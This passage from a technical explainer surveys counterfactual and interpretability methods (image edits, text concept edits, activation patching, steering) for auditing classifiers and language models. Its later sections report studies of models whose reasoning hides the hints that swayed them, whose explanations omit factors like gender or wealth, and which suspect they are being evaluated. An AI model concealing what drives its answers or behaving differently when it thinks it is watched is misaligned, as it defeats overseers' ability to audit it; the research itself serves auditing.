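They then used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions to examine a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs of freight cars and passenger cars. The top direction, automatically named "bin", changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks and graffiti came next. The tracks, with 40 verified flips, were a new shortcut, while earlier research had identified graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars.

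Working out what the directions meant required looking at the images. The "tracks" direction turned out to be a view straight down a receding railway line, often with no car in it, and the classifier labelled these empty tracks "freight car".

### Repairing the classifier

Once a person has marked a direction as a shortcut, DiDAE can generate training images to repair the model. If an edit changes only the shortcut and flips the model's predicted label, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label. The person doesn't have to judge each image because the decision about a direction applies to every image made with it.

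For the freight cars, Bender and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each type of car with and without tracks, then averaged the four results. One round of repair raised the average from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the error.

This is weak evidence for the repair, because the classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car would raise the average by 0.9 percentage points, more than the reported gain. Some of the new training images labeled "passenger car" may also show an empty track.

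The other repairs had larger effects. Average accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1% for the fireboats, from 74% to 87% in a test with synthetic numbers, and from 57% to 64% for a classifier that told crocodiles from lizards partly by the background. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% for fireboats and lifeboats without a water jet but only from 98.8% to 99.3% for those with one, as expected from a repair that removes reliance on water jets.

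Bender and colleagues also tried deleting the shortcut's direction from the embedding and retraining a linear classifier. On a task about blond hair, this removed 22.6% of the remaining error, while training on the edited images removed 70.6%. They attribute the gap to large pretrained encoders spreading a concept over several redundant directions. For the same reason, moving along one direction may underestimate how much a classifier depends on an attribute.

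### Speed and limits

DiDAE needs no gradients and inverts each photograph only once for all directions. In a comparison with rerun older methods on small synthetic images, it made 47.8 counterfactuals per second, about 2,400 times as many as SCE, a gradient-based method. On larger images of tissue, DiDAE was only 17 times as fast. These speeds exclude the time to train the diffusion model, but users can download a trained one for everyday photographs.

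Bender and colleagues state several limits of DiDAE. It depends on the quality of its dictionary and generator. If a direction means nothing to people, edits along it are repeatable but not interpretable. Verification confirms that a coefficient moved but doesn't show that the change matches the direction's name. On ImageNet, many edits are far from minimal, and edits for "tracks" often rearrange the whole scene instead of adding rails.

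When an edit removes the car, changes the viewpoint and adds rails, any of these changes could have flipped the label, so the freight-car result does not establish that rail tracks cause the error. Running the classifier on real photographs of empty tracks, and of passenger cars beside prominent tracks, would help separate their effects.

### Editing an embedding without making an image

Some classifiers take an embedding as their input, so an auditor can edit the embedding instead of the image. Baia and Cavallaro (2025) do this with DeX (Decompose and Explain) in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, where they test it on classifiers that label photographs "private" or "public". Their encoder places images and text in the same space, so subtracting the direction for "woman" from a photograph's embedding approximates the embedding of the same photograph without the woman.

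DeX first uses a vision-language model to describe the photograph and a language model to reduce the description to short tags. It then subtracts every combination of up to three tags and runs the classifier on each result. Ten tags give 175 combinations. For a photograph of a driving licence, subtracting "license, woman, issuing agency" changed the label to "public".

DeX found at least one such combination for 99.4% of the correctly classified private photographs in one dataset and for 92% in another. The edits are large, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 between the original and edited embeddings, or an angle of 50 degrees, so these rates should be compared with a baseline. When Baia and Cavallaro added 200 random noise vectors to each embedding instead, at least one flipped the label for 22% of the photographs in the first dataset and 46% in the second. Counting only flips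 with a confidence of at least 0.7 reduced these figures to 3% and 26%. Confident flips are therefore better evidence, though noise still produced many of them in the second dataset.

Skipping image generation avoids a generator's computation and errors, but without an image, nobody can see what else the subtraction changed. Subtracting "baby" also reduced the similarity to "one year old", as it should, but a less obvious side effect could go unnoticed.

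### Attributes that no direction covers

A traversal can test only the attributes that its directions can change. Moving along the ordinary StyleGAN2's directions flipped none of the retinal classifier's decisions, although the classifier was at least 95% accurate and must have been using something in the images. In DeX, the language model sometimes left "people" out of the tags, even when the description mentioned six people around a table, so DeX never tested whether their presence made the photograph private.

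Finding that an attribute has no effect is therefore informative only if the attribute visibly changed in the edited images. If no direction has much effect, the generator or dictionary is probably missing something.

An auditor can look for such gaps by measuring how well the available attributes predict the classifier's output. If the dictionary coefficients explain only 60% of the variation in its scores, the other 40% comes from attributes outside the dictionary or from interactions that a linear model can't represent. The photographs with the largest prediction errors are a good place to look for the missing attribute. Once the auditor has a guess, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion, they can label which photographs in a sample contain it and use Procrustes to add a direction. If the encoder doesn't capture the ruler or the generator can't produce one, the auditor has to edit real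 photographs or take new ones.

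## Changing text to explain a language model's answer

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every edit adds, removes or swaps whole tokens. An auditor can darken a skin lesion in a photograph by one grey level, but can't change "man" to "woman" gradually. Because gradient descent can't take a small step from one sentence to another, most methods propose complete edits and test them one by one.

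Large language models usually sample each token of an answer from probabilities they compute, so the same question can get "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. The effect of an edit is therefore the difference between the distributions of answers to the original and edited text, and the auditor has to estimate both from repeated runs.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to approve a loan, and an auditor wants to know whether self-employment affects the answer. The auditor runs the original application 100 times and gets 70 "yes" answers. After changing "employed" to "self-employed", they get 55 out of 100. The share of "yes" has fallen by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

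$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.068.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from a fall of 1.7 points to one of 28.3. The edit probably matters, but its effect could be trivial or very large. With 400 runs per version and the same shares, the interval would narrow to 8.4 to 21.6 points.

This interval covers only sampling randomness. Language models also react to changes in wording that don't matter to people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing a comma can change the output, so the auditor should also test some harmless rewordings. If these move the share of "yes" by up to 12 points, a 15-point fall is weak evidence that self-employment affects the answer. Writing the self-employment edit in several ways and averaging the results gives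 a better estimate.

When there are more than two possible answers, researchers often compare the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure $D_{KL}$ used in training VAEs. For the loan it is

$$0.55 \ln\frac{0.55}{0.70} + 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.30} \approx 0.05.$$

The KL divergence measures how much the answers changed, but not in which direction. It also can't be negative, so sampling noise makes the estimate too large on average. Two identical yes-or-no prompts with 100 runs each would have an estimated divergence of about 0.01 on average.

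### From deleted words to edited concepts

The simplest edit is to delete a word, as LIME does. In "the waiter was not rude", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, and deleting "waiter" leaves a fragment that is as unrealistic as an off-manifold image. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which models still predicted a sentiment after every word that expressed one was removed. The models may have been guessing from general knowledge, or they may have inferred the sentiment from the remaining words, as one could from "we left before dessert".

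Two methods from 2021 replace words instead. MiCE, by Alexis Ross, Ana Marasović and Matthew Peters, looks for the smallest edit that changes a classifier's decision. It masks the words with the largest gradients, uses a language model to fill the gaps with words that suit the other label, and searches for the smallest share of masked words that works. Polyjuice, by Tongshuang Wu, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, is a language model trained to rewrite a sentence in a requested way, such as adding a negation. It doesn't use the classifier, so the user has to run the classifier on the rewrites to see which ones change the decision.

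A single concept can appear in many words, however. Changing an applicant's gender may require a new first name, new pronouns and "her husband" in place of "his wife". Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, leave such edits to a second language model:

1. The second model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders.
2. It identifies each concept's current value and suggests plausible alternatives.
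3. It rewrites the question with one value changed or removed and everything else the same.
4. The target model answers the original and the edited question many times.

Matton and colleagues found the edits good in general but not free of errors. Before using an edit, an auditor can run four checks:

- Compare the two texts word by word and account for every difference.
- Have people label all the concepts in both texts without knowing which text is the original. Only the intended label should differ.
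- Have the second model rewrite the text without changing any concept. The target model's answers should stay about the same.
- Change the concept back and see whether the original distribution of answers returns.

Some concepts can't be changed alone. If an auditor changes a candidate's age from 54 to 26 and the text mentions thirty years of experience, the auditor must either change the experience too, which tests two concepts at once, or leave a contradiction in the text.

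### Measuring the effect of a concept

Let $x$ be a text, $x'$ the same text with one concept changed, and $f$ the target model's output. The concept effect for this text is $f(x') - f(x)$. Averaging it over many pairs gives the effect for a whole dataset:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x'_i) - f(x_i)\bigr].$$

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, an "excellent lobster" might become a "terrible lobster" while the comment about a rude waiter stayed the same. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled every aspect of each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value. Five people also gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars.

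The researchers then trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the overall rating. The table shows the average change in stars when one aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's rating | Change in BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but BERT reacted to service about 45% more strongly than people did.

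They also tested how well explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited reviews. The best was a simple baseline that finds a different real review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two other methods matched it on any of the three error measures. One removes a concept from the model's internal representation, and the other fits a simple model that predicts the target model's output from the labels of all four aspects. The comparison somewhat favoured the baseline, because several of the other methods lacked its information about which change to predict.

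Newer language models can write the texts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used structural causal models and Pearl's three steps to build three datasets of texts about 300 words long. In their model of job applications, gender affects a candidate's quality only through factors such as education and work experience. To create a pair, a program changes the gender, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write both applications from the same template and personal background.

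The resulting effect of gender includes the changes in education and experience that follow from it, whereas CEBaB's editors changed one aspect and kept the rest the same. An auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to the word "woman" needs a CEBaB-style edit.

Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five target models. The best method for individual texts matched each text with a similar one that had the desired concept value. Its average error was 0.34, compared with 0.55 for edits written by a language model. Matching also ordered pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time, while the edits did so 49% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

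Earlier researchers had found the opposite on CEBaB, where written edits beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, whose edits CEBaB treats as the truth. But LIBERTy may have its own bias, because the matched texts come from the same generator as the correct answers. So neither benchmark settles which method is better for real documents.

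Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o reacts little to demographic concepts, probably because of its safety training. In job applications, for example, changing a candidate's age moved GPT-4o's output by 0.36, compared with 0.91 for the true effect in the causal model. But low sensitivity in one task is not evidence of low sensitivity in another. In interviews about violence against nurses, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models, at 0.72 compared with a true effect of 0.48.

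### Testing what a model says about its own answer

Language models can explain their answers in words, and editing the input text can test whether those explanations are faithful. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ran such consistency checks in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

In one of Matton and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 26-year-old, now a man, only 30 times. The model's explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

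To measure this over many concepts, Matton and colleagues give each concept two scores. The first measures the concept's effect as the average KL divergence between the answers to the edited and original questions. The second is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores over the concepts in a question. They collected 50 answers per version of each question and used a statistical model that pools information across questions, because estimates from single questions would be too noisy.

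They tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. On the bias questions, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these figures don't establish that the older GPT-3.5 was more faithful.

One question shows what the score can hide. A rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. One is checking the oven and the other is asking for help with measurements, and the model must say who is incompetent.

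| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's faithfulness on this question is −0.34, because its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which barely affected its answers, and never their wealth, which had the largest effect. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72, although its explanations also almost never mentioned one concept that had a large effect. An auditor should therefore check for individual omissions as well as measure the overall correlation.

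The edits also revealed an influence that GPT-4o had left out of its explanations. It nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered caution learned in safety training.

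A more demanding test is whether a model can produce a counterfactual for its own decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used three small prediction tasks about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run a model on all of them and, for any given input, find the closest one with the other answer. They then asked the model to change an input so that its answer would change, and tested the changed input in a new conversation.

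Distance is the average change across all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. The houses had four features and one to five bedrooms, so an extra bedroom counts as $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 0.0625$. Without further instructions, OpenAI's o3 always changed the answer, but for houses it went an average of 0.42 further than necessary. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house in the dataset.

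When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, o3's edits worked about 40% of the time. Across all seven models, the success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the closest counterfactual for more than 32% of the inputs in any task.

Unstable decisions don't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. The researchers found no attempt in DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning to predict its own answers. Telling it to predict them raised its success rate on houses only from 21% to 23%.

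Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They checked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. Five other language models acted as observers, first without the explanation and then with it. If their accuracy was $a_0$ without it and $a_1$ with it, the score is

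$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

Raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would remove a third of the errors, for a score of 0.33. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that its explanations contain some information about itself that is unavailable to other models.

The two results are compatible because an explanation can help an observer guess by naming the right factors, without showing where the decision changes. However, GPT-5.2's explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 7.7% of cases. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

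### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text shows what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

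Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public. He asked 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

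For DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. His hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The judging method can change the rate considerably. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three automatic judges rated the same 10,276 cases and found acknowledgement rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest judge required the reasoning to rely on the hint, while the keyword search accepted any mention of it. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the judges are the same.

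Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared models' reasoning with the final answers that users read. In 55.4% of cases, keywords related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared only in the answer in 0.5% of cases and in neither in 11.8%.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledges it (strict judge) | Keywords in the reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 72.2% |
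| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| The answer comes from a leaked key | 79.4% | 62.7% |

The keyword figures probably exaggerate how often the reasoning refers to the hint. For the hint about an earlier choice, one keyword was "consistent", which is common in scientific reasoning, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer. Young also ran each version only once, so some answers may have switched to the hinted option because of the changed wording rather than the hint's content. Repeated runs with a neutral sentence in place of the hint would show how often that happens.

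### Resampling a step of the reasoning

An auditor can also change the reasoning itself. Cutting it off after each sentence and forcing an answer shows when the answer changes, but not which sentence made the later steps inevitable. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model continue from each point many times:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including a sentence $S$, and generate 100 continuations, each ending in an answer.
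2. Remove $S$ and generate another 100 continuations from the same point, each with a new sentence $T$ in its place.
3. Discard the continuations in which $T$ means about the same as $S$.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the remaining answers and those from step 1.

One of their test problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each suggest 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. Suppose $S$ points this out, and 90% of the continuations with $S$ end in 19, compared with 60% of those in which $T$ says something else. If all the others answer 20, the importance of $S$ is

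$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31.$$

If 70 of the 100 replacements made the same point as $S$ and step 3 were skipped, 81% of all the answers would be 19, and the importance would fall to 0.04. But discarding those 70 leaves only 30 continuations, so the estimate of 60% would have a standard error of 9 points.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt influenced the final answer more than calculations did. When the researchers made the model answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. A calculation can be necessary for the answer and still have little importance under resampling, because the model would have done it anyway once it had chosen the plan.

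Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average chain had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take about 30 million tokens. But the target model writes every replacement, so the new text is something it could have produced anyway. Inserting sentences doesn't guarantee this. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons for avoiding an expected answer, such as Einstein, into the model's reasoning. Some of these reasons sounded plausible, while others expressed hatred of humans.

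### When an edit changes behaviour by looking artificial

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on edits are unreliable for language models. An unnatural text can trigger a refusal, and a text written by another language model can contain patterns that the target model exploits. Models also tend to prefer their own writing. This may be a problem in Matton and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o edited the questions for all three target models, including GPT-4o itself.

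Refusals are at least easy to count. In the loan example, suppose 100 runs after the edit gave 55 "yes", 25 "no" and 20 refusals. Among the runs that gave an answer, 69% said "yes", almost the same as the original 70%, so refusals could account for the whole drop from 70% to 55%. The refusals may come from a flaw in the edit, or they may be a finding if the model also refuses to assess real self-employed applicants. Testing genuine applications from self-employed people would help show which.

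Real cases also avoid the artefacts of generated text. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had already taken this approach in February, comparing records from existing datasets that differed in at most two features. But the auditor can't always find a pair that differs only in the concept of interest. When an edit is necessary, the same editor can also rewrite the original without changing its meaning, so that both versions are equally artificial. Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they aren't proposing to give up on faithfulness.

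A newer problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model may answer differently when the text looks like a test, which can distort the measured effect of an edit in either direction. If an edited application mentions the applicant's race in an odd place, the model may answer more cautiously because the text resembles a test for bias, and the auditor may mistake this caution for an effect of race. If both versions look like a test, the model may treat them equally and appear unbiased, even though it would treat real applicants differently depending on their race. Making the two versions equally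 artificial prevents the first error but not the second.

An auditor can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and analyse those runs separately. But if 96 of 100 runs contain such a remark, the auditor has only four left for studying how the model behaves when it doesn't mention a test, and it may have been suspicious in those too without writing it down. Ordinary loan applications may arouse less suspicion than the evaluations in AISI's test, especially if the auditor takes them from the bank's records and submits them through the bank's usual system.

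## Changing a model's internal activations

Editing the input text can change a language model's answer without showing where in the network the edit took effect. An auditor who can run the model on their own hardware can look for that place by changing the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes on. In a transformer, every token has its own list of these numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the list through attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

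### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching takes an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". To find out which activations carry the landmark, the auditor can proceed as follows:

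1. Run the model on the clean prompt, here the one about the Colosseum, and save all activations.
2. Run it on the changed prompt, here the one about the Louvre, and record the output.
3. Run the changed prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean answer.
5. Repeat for other layers, tokens and components.

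A convenient measure is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose this difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the changed run, and 2.0 after patching. The share of the effect recovered is

$$\frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 75\%.$$

The shares for different activations don't have to add up to 100%. A later activation often contains what an earlier one contributed, so restoring either may recover the same 75%.

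The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching between them won't reveal the components that track the language or the type of question. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt to find the components that track language.

They prefer logit differences to probabilities, which barely change when the model is already confident. But a logit difference can also mislead. If a patch damages the model so badly that "Rome" and "Paris" get equal logits, the difference is 0, and the formula counts this as a 25% recovery. The auditor should therefore check that the logit for "Rome" itself has risen.

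### Necessary, sufficient or redundant

Denoising copies clean activations into the changed run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies activations from the changed run into the clean one to test whether the original activation is necessary to keep the answer. The results can differ greatly when another component carries the same information. For example, restoring an activation might recover 75% of the effect, while overwriting it lowers the clean difference only from 3.0 to 2.8, or 5% of the effect.

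Suppose the answer depends on two components:

| How they combine | Noise one | Noise both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No effect | Answer lost | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Both are needed | Answer lost | Answer lost | No effect | Answer returns |

When either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, noising them one at a time suggests that neither matters, just as hiding one of the two dogs did. Denoising them one at a time makes each look like the whole explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the latter mistake, since a successful patch identifies one way to control the behaviour and other pathways may work equally well. It helps to use both noising and denoising, and patching suspected duplicates together shows whether they are redundant.

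Some redundancy appears only when an experiment disables part of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when another attention head stops working, and cite research in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

Denoising can also credit a late component for work done by earlier ones. In a toy example from the same guide, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its saved value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone has no effect, although the model can't produce the answer without it.

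### Moving along a direction in the hidden state

An auditor can also shift an activation step by step instead of copying it. This is a latent traversal inside the target model. The usual direction is a steering vector $v$, the mean activation over texts that express a concept minus the mean over texts that don't. The auditor replaces the hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ and records the model's decision for several values of the step size $\alpha$.

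A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations can also provide a dictionary of directions, called features, as one did for DiDAE's image embeddings. The auditor can then raise one feature or set it to zero without listing concepts in advance.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues used steering vectors to test what influences the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then steered the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points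 turns an even choice into a 77% preference.

Each shift was half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change. The result shows that these directions can influence the model's choices, but ordinary variation along them may have a much smaller effect.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied the step size $\alpha$ mathematically and on eleven language models. As $\alpha$ rises, the share of answers that express the concept usually follows an S-shaped curve. The model's prediction error on ordinary text rises with the square of $\alpha$ at first, so doubling a small step roughly quadruples the increase in error. At very large steps, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

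Adding a large number to a model's activations can hide the differences between prompts, because normalisation rescales the activations before the output. Suppose two prompts lead to the activations (4, 3) and (−4, 3), and the model rescales each to length 1. They become (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are easy to tell apart. If an auditor adds 37 to the second number before the rescaling, they become about (0.1, 1.0) and (−0.1, 1.0), which are nearly the same.

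Other signs of too large a step are easier to see:

- **A few tokens dominate.** Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the most probable token was sometimes just a full stop or a dash.
- **The text becomes incoherent.** In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and steered text was more often repetitive or disconnected.
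- **Something unrelated changes.** In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the largest step that doesn't make the output degenerate, then choosing the best smaller step that keeps the damage within a fixed limit. They also found that steering in middle to late layers favoured words more closely related to the concept. An auditor should report the decision at several step sizes, because a flip that occurs only near the point of breakdown is weak evidence of how the model normally behaves. The auditor should also compare the results with those from random directions of the same length.

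### Neutralising race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this kind of edit to models that decide whether to interview a job applicant. In simple tests with instructions against bias, the models treated matched applicants about equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications for these decisions.

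The researchers calculated a direction for race and another for gender from a separate set of synthetic texts. At each layer, they moved every applicant's activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. Suppose the average position along the gender direction is 12 for men and 8 for women. An applicant at 11 would move by 1, to the midpoint of 10, whereas setting the value to zero would move it by 11. In preliminary tests, setting the values to zero left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give a valid answer.

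Moving to the midpoint reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral but by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

The edit also helped explain a gap whose cause was less obvious. The researchers removed names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network for either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The models again favoured one group, but differences in the colleges' prestige or location could have caused this. Neutralising the race direction greatly reduced the gap. Since this direction came from unrelated texts, the result suggests that the models were responding to race.

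These figures describe groups of applicants, so to examine one rejection, an auditor would compare the logits for "yes" and "no" with and without the edit. Editing requires access to the activations, so Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in commercial models such as GPT-4o but could edit only open models.

Steering can also change a decision through information that the model normally ignores. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering along a direction for expertise noticeably affected hiring decisions in every model tested, although the Llama models normally relied on other attributes.

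### Activations outside their usual range

An edited activation can be as unrealistic as a photograph with a black square in it. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching single coordinates eventually produces a point outside the natural region, for nearly every shape of region. They also found activations outside the natural distribution when they tested mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and a method that learns which directions to patch.

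An activation unlike natural ones is harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It is misleading if it triggers a pathway that natural inputs never activate, because the output may then change as the auditor predicted, but for a different reason. It may also change behaviour on inputs that the auditor didn't test. Measuring the distance from natural activations can't distinguish these cases.

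Keeping the edits realistic reduces the risk. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that kept patched activations closer to natural ones, and this didn't make the patches less accurate in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (*In-Distribution Steering*, 2025) adjust the step size based on where each input lies within the natural distribution, and report that the text stays coherent.

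### The dispute over dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along a single direction can seem to locate information that the model doesn't use there. Its toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

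Patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This happens because the difference between the inputs in $h_1$, which is disconnected, activates $h_2$, which is normally dormant, when patched along this direction. The result makes it seem that the network stores $x$ along this direction, although $h_3$ hasn't changed.

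The researchers then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They patched between versions with the two names in opposite order, aiming to make the model answer "John". They used gradient descent to find the most effective direction at each of two places. As a check, they repeated the patches without the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights cancel.

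| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, yet one direction within it seemed to account for almost half of the effect. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its apparent contribution. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, and Makelov and colleagues consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

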